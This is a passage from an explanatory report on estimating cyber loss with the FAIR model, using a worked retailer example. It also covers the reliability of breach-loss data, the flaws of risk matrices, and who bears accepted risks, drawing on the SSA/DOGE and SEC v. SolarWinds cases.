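| Expected loss per year | $260,000 | $104,000 |
| Cost of the keys per year | $0 | $120,000 |
| Expected loss plus cost | $260,000 | $224,000 |
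| Chance of losing more than $3 million in a year | 5.8% | 2.4% |

The keys reduce the expected loss by $156,000 and cost $120,000, so on average the retailer comes out $36,000 ahead each year. But if outsiders reacted to 20% of thefts instead of 30%, the mean loss would be $1 million per theft, the keys would save $120,000, and the retailer would only break even. An analyst who reports the $36,000 gain should also report which estimate could eliminate it.

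The keys are what The Open Group calls *vulnerability controls*, which make attempts more likely to fail. *Avoidance controls* such as firewalls keep attackers from reaching the system, *deterrent controls* discourage them from trying, and *responsive controls* such as backups reduce the losses from an attack that succeeds. Identifying which factor a control changes is useful because a control that changes none of them doesn't reduce the risk.

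Analysts can also wrongly assume that a control always works. FAIR-CAM, the FAIR Institute's extension to the model, includes the measures an organization takes to keep its other controls working. If staff at the retailer bypass the keys for a tenth of the year, an attack's average chance of success is 4.6%, and the expected loss rises from $104,000 to about $120,000.

Buying the keys still leaves a 2.4% chance of losing more than $3 million in a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 21%. A retailer with $50 million in the bank could survive that loss, while one with $2 million might have to close. The Open Group distinguishes an organization's tolerance for loss from its *capacity* for loss, which is how much it can lose and stay solvent. Two retailers with the same capacity can reasonably choose different tolerances.

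Expected loss isn't enough to decide this, because it gives the same weight to a dollar lost in a mild year and a dollar lost in the year that bankrupts the company. At $170,000, the keys would no longer pay for themselves on average, but the owners of the smaller retailer might still buy them, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their expected loss from fires. The owners might also decide that even 2.4% is too much and store less customer data.

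### Replacing the fixed values with ranges

The analyst now replaces the fixed values with 90% ranges: 0.8 to 4 attempts a year, a 4% to 20% chance that each succeeds, a primary loss of $0.1 million to $1 million, and a secondary loss of $0.6 million to $8 million. With the keys, the chance of success falls to between 1.6% and 8%. The chance that outsiders react stays at 30%. The analyst models each range as a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly low but a few are very high. The Open Group recommends this distribution for losses with a "fat tail", meaning a small chance of an extremely large loss.

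No simple formula combines all these ranges, so analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer simulates the year thousands of times with values drawn at random from the ranges. In one run, it might draw 1.5 attempts a year and an 8% chance of success, which gives an average of 0.12 thefts a year. It then draws the number of thefts at that rate and gets none, so the year's loss is zero. In another run, it might get one theft with a primary loss of $0.5 million. It then draws whether customers sue, and they do, which adds a secondary loss of $2.2 million for a total of $2.7 million. After 10,000 runs, the analyst counts how many ended with a loss above each amount.

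These counts form a *loss exceedance curve*, a graph of the probability that a year's losses will exceed each amount. The amounts run along the bottom and the probabilities up the side. The table gives points on the curve for the retailer, with the results from the fixed values for comparison:

| Chance that the year's loss exceeds | Fixed values, no keys | Fixed values, with keys | Ranges, no keys | Ranges, with keys |
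|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 18.1% | 7.7% | 17.5% | 7.6% |
| $2 million | 5.8% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| $3 million | 5.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| $5 million | 0.2% | 0.03% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| $10 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The ranges have almost the same averages as the fixed values, so the expected loss without the keys barely changes, from $260,000 to about $264,000. The chances of a large loss change much more. With fixed values, every expensive theft costs $3.4 million, just above the $3 million line. With ranges, most expensive thefts cost less than $3 million, but a few cost far more. The ranges therefore halve the chance of losing more than $3 million and make a loss above $5 million several times as likely. As a result, the risk looks smaller to a retailer that worries about a $3 million loss and larger to one that would fail at $5 million.

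The table is also more precise than the estimates behind it, and its decimals are useful only for checking the arithmetic. Under The Open Group's rule, a result should have no more significant digits than the least precise input, so an analyst reporting to the retailer's owners should round 2.7% to 3%.

The choice of software can also change the curve. pyfair, a free program for FAIR calculations, multiplies the frequency by the loss without rounding the frequency to a whole number of events. According to its documentation, this lets users model rare events, such as entering 0.01 for something that happens once a century. But if the retailer enters a frequency of 0.2 and a mean loss of $1.3 million, the result is a loss of $260,000 in every simulated year. The average is correct, but the curve no longer shows any chance of losing more than $3 million. Anyone who relies on a loss exceedance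 curve therefore needs to know whether the software simulated whole events.

A reader also needs to check whether a curve shows losses for a year or for a single attack. *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room*, an article from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and risk managers, describes a ransomware attack that, if it happens, has a 60% chance of costing more than $20 million and a 20% chance of costing more than $60 million. Those percentages don't include the chance that the attack happens. In the retailer's fixed-value example, the chance of losing more than $3 million is 30% once a theft has happened but only 5.8% in a given year, so confusing the two would misjudge the risk by a factor of about five.

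The simulation also assumes independence. The Open Group's model treats its risk factors as independent of one another, and the Poisson distribution assumes that one theft doesn't make another more likely. If a gang sells the retailer's passwords to three other gangs, several thefts could follow in the same month. The average might be about right over many years, but very bad years would be more common than the curve shows.

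### What the figure adds to a sign-off

The most immediate benefit is that the signer can compare risks. If the same $120,000 would reduce the expected loss from a warehouse fire by $300,000, the retailer should probably deal with the fire risk first. Labels such as "high" and "moderate" are often too broad for this comparison. On The Open Group's example rating scale, any expected loss from $100,000 to $999,999 a year is moderate. The retailer's risk would be moderate both before and after it bought the keys, even though they cut the expected loss by more than half.

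The same figure can be used to estimate the expected loss from a delay. Suppose the retailer is about to launch a new website and needs three months to issue the keys. Launching without them would add $39,000 to the expected loss over those months, a quarter of the $156,000 that the keys save in a year. If waiting would cost the retailer $500,000 in profit, there is a good case for launching now and setting a deadline for the keys. But if the three months turn into two years, the added expected loss is $312,000. Seeing that amount makes it easier for everyone to take a due date in a plan of action and milestones seriously.

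Lastly, the signer can check the risk against a tolerance the organization has already stated. Freund's *From Measurement to Management* (2024) notes that the 2024 edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework calls for such statements. Suppose the retailer's owners have said they will accept no more than a 2% chance of losing over $3 million in a year. The ranges give a 2.7% chance without the keys, which is above the limit, and a 1.0% chance with them, which is within it. The fixed values give a 2.4% chance even with the keys, which is above the limit. When the choice of method decides whether a risk passes, the signer should see both results and know why they differ.

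The owners could also state their tolerance at several amounts, for example 2% for $3 million and 0.25% for $5 million. With the keys, the retailer would then meet the first limit but exceed the second. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* describes a model by Hubbard and Richard Seiersen that compares risk with tolerance across the whole range of losses. It plots one curve for the risk before controls, one for the residual risk and one for the organization's tolerance. Wherever the residual curve lies above the tolerance curve, the organization is running more risk than it said it would accept.

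A low loss estimate can still be falsely reassuring. The Open Group wants analysts to mark a risk as *fragile* if attacks are frequent and only one control is keeping losses down, and as *unstable* if there are no preventive controls and losses are low only because attacks are rare. Its example of an unstable risk is theft by a dishonest database administrator. Few administrators steal data, but often nothing would stop one who tried. The retailer's risk could also change quickly. If attempts rose from 2 to 20 a year, the retailer would expect to lose more than $1 million a year even with the keys.

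Jones wants the sign-off to keep the estimate separate from the decision. Kutler reports in *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk* that Jones thinks the risk owner should be the executive who will have to cover the losses. The security chief should sign the acceptance form only to confirm that the information is accurate and that the owner understands the risk and the alternatives, and should not have to answer for the business decision. Jones also expects that executives who see risk in terms that mean something to them will not accept just any amount of it.

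That may be optimistic, because nothing in the model stops an executive from accepting a 10% chance of bankruptcy. An analyst can't set the limit for the executive, and The Open Group considers it inappropriate for analysts to build their own tolerance for loss into a rating scale. They may draft a scale if management is too busy, but management has to approve it. The retailer's analyst can work out that the keys reduce the chance of losing more than $3 million in a year from 2.7% to 1.0%, but the owners have to decide whether they are willing to accept that risk.

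## How far can estimates of cyber loss be trusted?

The retailer's owners can rely on the analyst's figures only if the ranges used to produce them were roughly right, and running 10,000 simulated years doesn't improve those ranges. If the analyst guessed that criminals attack 0.8 to 4 times a year and the true figure is 12, the loss exceedance curve will look just as smooth but will be far too low.

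Many security professionals doubt that anyone can supply good ranges. *Modelling cyber risk*, a Risk.net article from 2018 or earlier, quotes JP Morgan's security chief, Rohan Amin, calling an estimate of a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". Practitioners in the article give several reasons. One employee who turns off the antivirus software to open an attachment can undo an expensive defense. A bank with poor security may escape attack for years because criminals assume that it is well protected. And a bank can't model its exposure to a flaw that no defender has discovered yet.

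Unlike fires and floods, attackers also choose when to act. Suppose the analyst gives each attempt on the retailer's login a 10% chance of success, but a criminal has already bought a working password. That criminal will attack and almost certainly get in. Brown and Cox (2011), writing about terrorism, show that experts' attack probabilities can be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the experts don't.

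*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) made the broadest criticism, after reviewing much of the research on measuring security from 1981 to 2008. Verendel classified the work by its perspective on security, what it tried to quantify, its assumptions and how it had been validated. He found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear", because researchers had seldom compared them with data from real systems. Many methods also used assumptions from other fields without good evidence that those assumptions held in security.

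*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a security practitioner's post on the Shostack + Friends blog, objects that Verendel set too strict a standard by asking whether numbers can represent security "correctly". The post argues that no set of numbers correctly represents a person's health either, but many aspects of health are worth measuring. The objection is fair, but doctors trust blood pressure readings because they can compare them with later strokes, and Verendel's complaint was that security had too few such comparisons.

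### What the loss data show

Organizations have generally considered data on their defenses, incidents and losses too sensitive to share, as Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues note in *Mind the Gap*. Analysts therefore depend on public records, news reports, surveys and insurance claims, and their loss estimates vary greatly depending on which of these they use.

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from sources such as breach notices, company filings and lawsuits. Most records include no loss figure, and the recorded figures mainly cover direct costs. As a check, the institute looked at 2024 incidents collected by Feedly, a service that monitors media coverage. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses 69,683 US insurance claims, of which 38,181 had recorded losses. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report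 2026* (2026) bases its global average cost on 602 breached organizations.

| Source | Median loss | Average loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon: insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | Seven figures | 2.5% exceed $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute: public records, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% exceed $32 million |
| Cyentia Institute: Feedly's media reports, 2024 | $28.5 million | Not given | 5% exceed $787 million |
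| IBM: breached organizations, 2025–2026 | Not given | $4.99 million | Not given |

The highest median estimate of cyber loss is more than 300 times the lowest. Journalists mostly report large breaches, so estimates based on news coverage miss many of the smaller losses that insurers record, such as a $40,000 claim from a small firm. Verizon withheld its exact average so that people would not quote it without the rest of the distribution.

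Verizon describes its figures as floors, because claims leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation, and policies cap what they pay. But it excluded claims on which the insurer paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible. Excluding many small losses raises the median, so the typical incident may cost less than $83,000, even though the largest ones cost more than the claims data show.

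The bias in public records is also hard to predict. *Frequency modeling alone can’t validate a FAIR estimate*, an article by the cyber insurer Resilience, cites a UK survey in which only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Resilience concludes that estimates based on disclosed breaches will be too low, but they could equally be too high if the breaches companies don't report are mostly small.

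Estimates from a single source can conflict. The Cyentia Institute's trend chart puts the median loss for 2024 at $2.9 million, but its comparison with Feedly puts it at $950,000. Cyentia's loss trends also differ by industry. From 2008 to 2024, the median loss rose about 25-fold in professional services and fell from $6.5 million to about $142,000 in retail. A retailer that relied on the 2008 figure would overestimate a typical loss in 2024 by a factor of about 45.

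### Is the problem getting worse?

One bad year is weak evidence that data breaches are getting worse. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) studied 4,571 US breaches made public since 2005, of which 2,253 had a count of the records exposed. The median was 383 records for accidental breaches and 3,141 for malicious ones, but the largest breach exposed 130 million. Statistical models with no trend in the size or frequency of breaches fitted the data better than models with one.

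The number of records exposed in data breaches can vary widely from year to year without any underlying trend. An industry report implied a 282% rise between 2012 and 2013, even after a correction to one large breach. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend, a rise that large occurred in 17.6% of the year-to-year comparisons.

Over a longer period, however, the Cyentia Institute's count of incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, with a plateau in the mid-2010s and a new rise from about 2019. New disclosure laws explain some of the early growth, so the count reflects changes in reporting as well as in attacks. In *SoK*, a review of studies of cyber harm, Woods and Böhme describe the increase in breaches as contested.

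The institute estimates that a typical retailer has a 7.3% chance of an incident in a year. This is still a useful starting point, but it is probably too high, because the calculation includes only organizations in the incident database and leaves out those that have never had a publicly known incident.

### How one event can dominate the average

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values are rare but still common enough to account for much of the total. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tested whether economic losses from cyber events follow a power law, a pattern with an especially heavy tail. They combined smaller events from insurance claims with a list of 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion, using the number of victims to estimate the losses. They found that a power law was plausible,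 and that each tenfold increase in size made an event only five to seven times less likely.

With a factor of six, a collection of 259 events might look like this:

| Loss per event | Number of events | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 216 | $216 million |
| $10 million | 36 | $360 million |
| $100 million | 6 | $600 million |
| $1 billion | 1 | $1,000 million |

The median loss is $1 million and the average is $8.4 million. The largest event accounts for 46% of the total, and without it the average would be $4.6 million. If the next event cost $10 billion, the average would rise to about $47 million. Each tier of loss size adds more to the total than the tier below it, so the average doesn't settle as more data come in. A power law with a tail this heavy has an infinite average if losses have no upper limit, and although real losses do have a limit, nobody knows how high it is.

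Actual losses show the same concentration. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused nearly 20% of the losses across the 103 extreme events in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition*. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers 10,402 insurance claims, companies with revenue of at least $2 billion made 2% of the claims but accounted for more than half of all incident costs.

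Cyber losses can be modeled despite their heavy tails. Woods and Böhme found that neither typical nor extreme cyber harms are exceptional, and Henderson and colleagues think their worst case is comparable to those in other kinds of insurance. Henderson and colleagues expect an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once in 206 years, an estimate extrapolated a long way from 30 years of catastrophes.

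The tail makes the choice of distribution important. Edwards and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution fitted breach sizes best overall, but the largest breaches deviated from it. They also could not distinguish its tail from the power law that an earlier study found. The FAIR standard leaves the choice to the analyst, as Linford explains in *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2*.

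The retailer's analyst gave a 90% range of $0.6 million to $8 million for the secondary loss and assumed a log-normal distribution. Under that distribution, a secondary loss, if it occurs, has about a 0.25% chance of exceeding $20 million. If losses above $8 million instead followed the power law in the table, the chance would be about 2.5%. Both distributions fit the analyst's range, and the analyst has probably not seen enough thefts to choose between them.

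### The alternative is usually a colored matrix

Supporters of FAIR reply that managers who reject these estimates still have to make decisions, and usually use something worse. The FAIR Institute's *Cyber Risk Is New but FAIR Analysis Applies Time-tested Techniques* says the usual alternative is high, medium and low ratings on a heat map. That comparison is a better argument than the paper's suggestion that experts resist FAIR partly because they dislike novelty, which may be true but does not answer Amin's objection.

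A heat map, or *risk matrix*, sorts risks into boxes by likelihood and impact and gives each box a color. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Even the simplest matrix can do this. Suppose it divides likelihood at 50% a year and loss at $500,000. A risk is red if it is above both lines, green if below both, and yellow if above only one.

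| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost laptops | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Yellow |
| Stolen database | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Green |

The matrix ranks the laptops above the database, although the database has more than twice the expected loss. It does so because a 65% chance passes the cutoff for a higher likelihood category and a 40% chance doesn't, however small the loss. Every matrix with rectangular boxes has this problem, because risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve that cuts across the boxes.

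The errors can be systematic. In both rows of the table, the chance as a fraction and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. Among all risks with that sum, every yellow risk has a smaller expected loss than every green one, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two colors wrong and does worse than random guessing. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that this can happen when likelihood falls as impact rises. Security risks often follow this pattern, since small incidents are common and disasters are rare.

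Cox's proof assumes that the manager knows each likelihood and loss exactly. It shows that a matrix adds errors to good information, but it doesn't show that the inputs to a FAIR analysis are good. A quantified estimate can still have another advantage over a yellow box in a matrix, because it is specific enough to be much easier to refute. FAIR Institute's *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia's Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)* compared recorded losses with a popular rule that each stolen record costs $150, and found that the rule routinely overestimated losses by $10 million.

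### Do analysts agree, and are they right?

If two competent analysts give very different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) compared how security experts ranked a set of attacks. For one attack, a client who asked a single expert could have received any of ten possible rankings. Some groups of experts were much more consistent than others.

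Clear instructions seem to help assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written rubric to score the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 60% of the controls and came within one point on 96.7%. They tended to disagree when documents described a control but nothing proved that anyone enforced it. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters practiced on two examples before applying a rubric to security threats, and 92.5% of their 120 ratings led to the same severity band as the original rater's.

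These experiments tested scores and bands, which are easier to agree on than a dollar range. Eight people who follow the same rubric can also all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

Calibration training, the imaginary bets described earlier, is meant to improve accuracy. An analyst can practice on quiz questions and learn the answers within minutes. But when a retailer expects one theft every five years, the analyst gets very little feedback on theft estimates, and someone who has learned to give good ranges for quiz questions may still give poor ones for thefts.

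FAIR has no built-in step for checking estimates against later losses. Resilience points out that a sponsor can explain away any surprising loss as a rare event the model had allowed for, though Resilience has a commercial interest because it sells models tied to its own claims data. A forecast by Edwards and colleagues shows why checking is difficult. In September 2015, they gave a 25.7% chance of a US breach of at least 80 million records within three years. Two years later, Equifax disclosed a breach affecting more than 140 million Americans. The breach doesn't refute the forecast, because events with a 25.7% chance should happen about a quarter of the time.

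A fair test needs many forecasts. If the retailer goes ten years without losing more than $3 million, the owners learn little about whether the annual chance was 1.0% or 2.7%, since the probability of ten such years is 90% in the first case and 76% in the second. Across 1,000 similar retailers, the two forecasts would predict about 10 and 27 large losses a year, a detectable difference. An insurer may have enough customers to run this test, but published tests of complete FAIR forecasts against later losses are rare, if they exist at all.

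*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) builds on FAIR's frequency branch but replaces expert judgment with a statistical model trained on security data from 110,924 machines at 23 organizations over 12 weeks. Each week, the model predicted which machines would be involved in a security incident the following week. When one machine had an incident and another didn't, the model had given the first a higher risk about 90% of the time. Its probabilities were well calibrated on average.

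The totals were much less predictable, differing from the predictions by far more than they would have if incidents on different machines were independent. This is probably because one attack or shared weakness can affect many machines at once. Predictions were also much worse in one period, which Peters and Eian attribute to a likely temporary change in attackers' behavior or in the organizations' systems or security procedures. They did not estimate the cost of incidents, and some of the incidents may not have been confirmed break-ins. The study is good evidence that frequent, closely monitored events can be predicted a week ahead, but it is little help in estimating the chance of a rare theft next year.

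### Decisions the estimates can support

An estimate is most useful when the decision would stay the same even if the estimate were badly wrong. The retailer's keys stop paying for themselves on average if the analyst has overestimated the savings by more than 30%, which is a small margin given how much the loss data differ. A control that saved the same $156,000 a year for $10,000 would be worth buying even if the true savings were only a fifteenth of that estimate.

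A comparison can also be right when an input is wrong, if the error affects both options equally. Suppose one login system cuts an attempt's chance of success to 4% and another, at the same price, cuts it to 6%. The first is better whether criminals attack twice a year or twenty times. The analyst still needs good evidence for the 4% and 6%, and Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistics relating security to harm give spurious results. For example, large companies may spend more on security and also attract more attacks, which can make the spending look harmful.

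Frequent losses are the easiest to estimate, because the organization soon finds out if its estimate was wrong. A company that loses 30 laptops a year can correct its forecast within months.

The estimates are much weaker evidence that a rare, ruinous loss is within tolerance. With the keys, the retailer's estimated chance of losing over $5 million in a year was 0.4%, above a limit of 0.25%. The retailer could never tell from its own experience whether such a loss happens one year in 250 or one year in 400. An authorizing official with hundreds of systems also can't safely combine the separate estimates as though the systems would fail independently.

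For losses of that size, the owners should ask whether the business could survive one and how to make it smaller. If the retailer deletes customer records it no longer needs, thieves will have less to steal, whether the annual chance of a theft is 1% or 10%.

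## Who bears the loss when an accepted risk comes true?

The retailer's owners can consider whether their business would survive a theft, but nobody consults their customers, who would also suffer from it. "Accepting" a risk can mean deciding to take it, answering for that decision, paying for the damage or suffering the harm, and these often fall to different people.

In the grants system, the Deputy Administrator allows the payment file to be sent unencrypted. If someone alters the file, the Deputy Administrator must answer to the head of the agency. The agency pays for the investigation and, if it replaces a stolen grant, pays that grant twice with taxpayers' money. The family that expected the grant on Friday spends another month in a motel.

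### Accepting a risk for other people

An authorizing official mostly accepts risks to others, unlike a patient who consents to surgery. Because NIST defines the risk to include harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation, the official formally accepts the family's risk along with the agency's. An official who follows this broad definition can't ignore a harm just because it doesn't affect the agency, but the definition gives the family no say. Of the people who take part in the authorization, the senior privacy official comes closest to representing the family, and NIST points to OMB's policy for settling a deadlock between that official and the authorizing official.

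A dispute at the Social Security Administration involved far more people. In 2025, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to copy the agency's master file of Social Security numbers to a cloud environment. NPR (2025) saw an internal form from June 16 in which career cybersecurity staff called the impact of unauthorized access "catastrophic" for beneficiaries and recommended against using real records. Michael Russo, an official affiliated with DOGE, approved the transfer anyway. In July, Aram Moghaddassi, the agency's chief information officer and a former DOGE member, granted a provisional authorization to operate. He wrote that the business need was greater than the security risk and added, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation."

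Moghaddassi could make the decision and answer for it, but he could not bear the harm himself. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), submitted on behalf of the agency's chief data officer, alleges that security lapses endangered the data of more than 300 million Americans. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), when Borges raised his concerns, a senior official noted that in the worst case the agency might have to issue everyone a new Social Security number.

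The agency told NPR that the copy had stayed inside its secure environment and that its security team oversaw the system. According to FedScoop, Borges said in his complaint that he had learned of no verified audit or oversight process for that environment. If the complaint is right, Moghaddassi accepted a risk that the agency had no reliable way to monitor.

### What happens to the signer

The authorize step is meant to provide accountability, but it includes no penalty for a bad decision. Once an official accepts a weakness, NIST doesn't require it to be listed in the plan of action and milestones, so it may have no repair deadline.

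At Social Security, most of the visible pressure has fallen on the agency. By September 2025, key DOGE members had moved into permanent jobs there, including its top technology posts (Hager, 2025, *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*). Ten months later, two senators were still demanding answers from the agency's commissioner (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*). In November 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sued for the agency's communications with DOGE (Bracken, 2026, *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*). The senators and the watchdog are still trying to find out what happened, and these efforts are far from disciplining anyone for it.

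Officials sometimes lose their jobs after a breach. The director of the Office of Personnel Management resigned in 2015 after a huge theft of personnel records, though as head of the agency rather than as the official who signed an authorization. There doesn't seem to be a public count of authorizing officials disciplined over risks they had accepted. Even if punishment is rare, fear of blame may make them more cautious, as it does some military officials.

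### How a company's loss is divided

Suppose criminals steal the retailer's customer database and the retailer loses $3.4 million, including fines and damages. Its customers lose another $5 million that nobody repays. This includes their losses from fraud and the hours they spend dealing with it. The retailer's insurance pays up to $2 million after a $500,000 deductible. These figures are invented.

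| Who bears the loss | Insurer pays | Insurer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's owners | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Insurer | $2 million | $0 |
| Customers | $5 million | $5 million |

With insurance, the people who chose to run the risk bear a sixth of the harm. The insurer might refuse to pay if, for example, the retailer had said on its application that all staff used security keys when some didn't. Policies also exclude certain causes of loss. Insurers cited a war exclusion to deny coverage for the drugmaker Merck's losses from NotPetya, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply. A company whose policy has such an exclusion may not know who bears its largest risk until a court decides.

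Contracts divide the loss further. If the company that hosts the database caused the theft but its contract caps its liability at one year's fees, the retailer can recover only that amount, say $200,000. The host's executives may have accepted a risk whose cost falls almost entirely on the retailer and its customers.

A FAIR analysis leaves out the customers' $5 million because it includes only the organization's own losses, and this can change the decision. The security keys reduce thefts from 0.2 to 0.08 a year, which saves the retailer an average of $156,000 a year. If every theft costs customers $5 million, the keys also save customers an average of 0.12 × $5 million = $600,000 a year. At a price of $170,000, the keys cost more than they save the retailer, but far less than the $756,000 they save the retailer and its customers together.

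The analyst could report the customers' loss on a separate line of the acceptance form. That loss would be $1 million a year without the keys and $400,000 with them. The owners might still refuse to buy the keys, but the form would then show the loss they were accepting on their customers' behalf.

### The case against SolarWinds and its security chief

SolarWinds sells network management software to companies and government agencies. Attackers got into its systems and inserted malicious code into three versions of its main product, Orion. The company then delivered the compromised software to more than 18,000 customers, though the attackers could enter a customer's systems only under certain conditions.

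In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that they had known about serious weaknesses while assuring the public that the company had strong passwords, limited access to sensitive data and secure software development. An engineer had warned in June 2018 that staff could connect to the network from devices the company didn't manage. According to the complaint, attackers used that route in January 2019.

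One piece of evidence was a September 2020 "Risk Acceptance Form", shared with Brown and others, which stated that engineers could not keep up with the security problems they were finding in the company's software. Brown had also signed internal statements that the security controls were adequate, and executives relied on those statements for the company's financial reports. The SEC (2023) sought civil penalties and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company.

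The case involved known weaknesses, but its main charge was fraud. The SEC accused Brown of misleading investors and alleged that the false statements would have broken the law even without the attack. The complaint does not name the engineer who gave the 2018 warning, or anyone else the SEC did not charge. The legal danger to an employee therefore came from knowing about a weakness and giving the public a different account, rather than from writing the weakness down.

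In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case but allowed fraud claims based on the security statement on the company's website, as Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways From the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* explains. He rejected claims based on the risk warnings in its financial filings, some of Brown's other public remarks, and certain disclosures after the attack. He also rejected the SEC's attempt to treat poor cybersecurity as a failure of internal accounting controls, which was the claim that came closest to holding a company responsible for the security weaknesses themselves. Security chiefs can still be liable for specific misleading statements, as Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* points out.

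The remaining claims never reached trial. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, but in November they asked it to dismiss the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision only to "the exercise of its discretion". Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* calls the reversal striking, because the agency had earlier indicated it would go to trial. The defendants agreed not to seek their attorney fees.

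Brown therefore spent two years as a defendant, but no court decided whether he was liable. Even a victory for the SEC would have left open whether someone who accepts a serious weakness and describes it truthfully is responsible for the damage.

### Why security chiefs don't want to sign

As Jones argued, the executive who will have to cover the losses should be the one to accept the risk. A security chief usually controls neither the product's budget nor its launch date. A security chief who signs anyway takes the blame for a breach, while the head of sales gets the revenue from an early launch.

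Personal liability adds to this reluctance. Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* surveyed 650 security chiefs, and 78% said they were concerned about their own liability for incidents. The figure was 56% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier*. The SEC dropped its case against Brown between the two reports, so the concern evidently doesn't depend on that one case. However, Splunk sells security software, and its survey doesn't measure how often anyone is held liable.

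ITPro's *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating* describes another vendor's survey, in which about a third of respondents saw a no-win situation, expecting trouble inside the company if they reported failings and prosecution if they didn't. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* summarizes a related fear among critics of the SolarWinds case, who thought the SEC would "weaponize" frank internal assessments and so discourage security chiefs from recording weaknesses. A company that responds by keeping vaguer records protects the people who sign, but it makes worse decisions as a result.

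The company can also protect its security chief by promising to cover legal costs and damages and by buying directors' and officers' insurance. SecurityInfoWatch's *Safeguarding the CISO* recommends that security chiefs ask about this insurance before they need it. With these protections, a signer who has to answer for a decision may pay little or nothing. That is reasonable for someone who acted in good faith, and few people would take the job if one breach could cost them their home. But it means that holding the signer responsible gives victims almost no compensation. Even without insurance, an executive with $5 million could cover only 0.25% of a $2 billion loss.

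### When the harm is larger than the company

A person or company can also be *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the full damages that a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this affects decisions made before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

Suppose a company with $200 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $20 million (1% × $2 billion), but the expected loss to the company is only $2 million (1% × $200 million). A safeguard costing $5 million would cut the chance of harm to 0.2%.

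| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | $20 million | $4 million |
| Society's loss plus the safeguard | $20 million | $9 million |
| Expected loss to the company | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Company's loss plus the safeguard | $2 million | $5.4 million |

Society gains $11 million from the safeguard, while the company loses $3.4 million by paying for it. An executive who looks only at the company's losses will turn it down and accept the larger risk, even if every estimate is accurate and the company expects to be sued for all the harm it causes.

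The legal rule makes some difference. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for any harm it causes, and in this example it needs more than $625 million in assets before the safeguard is worth buying. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Buying the safeguard would therefore remove its liability, so the safeguard is worth buying once the company has more than $500 million. This illustrates Shavell's result that negligence can induce proper care from companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause.

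The gap between private and social loss is greatest for the rare disasters that are hardest to estimate. A company's loss exceedance curve stops at the loss that would bankrupt it, but the harm to other people can be larger. If each of the 259 cyber events in the earlier collection had happened to a different company with $200 million, and the companies had counted losses only up to that amount, their estimates would have left out 37% of the total loss, all of it from the single $1 billion event.

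### How much of the loss the law can return

Lawsuits, disclosure rules and regulation can make a company bear more of the harm it causes. SolarWinds announced the attack in December 2020, and by the end of the month its share price had fallen by about 35%, which gave shareholders reason to want better security. But a fall in the share price does not compensate customers, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

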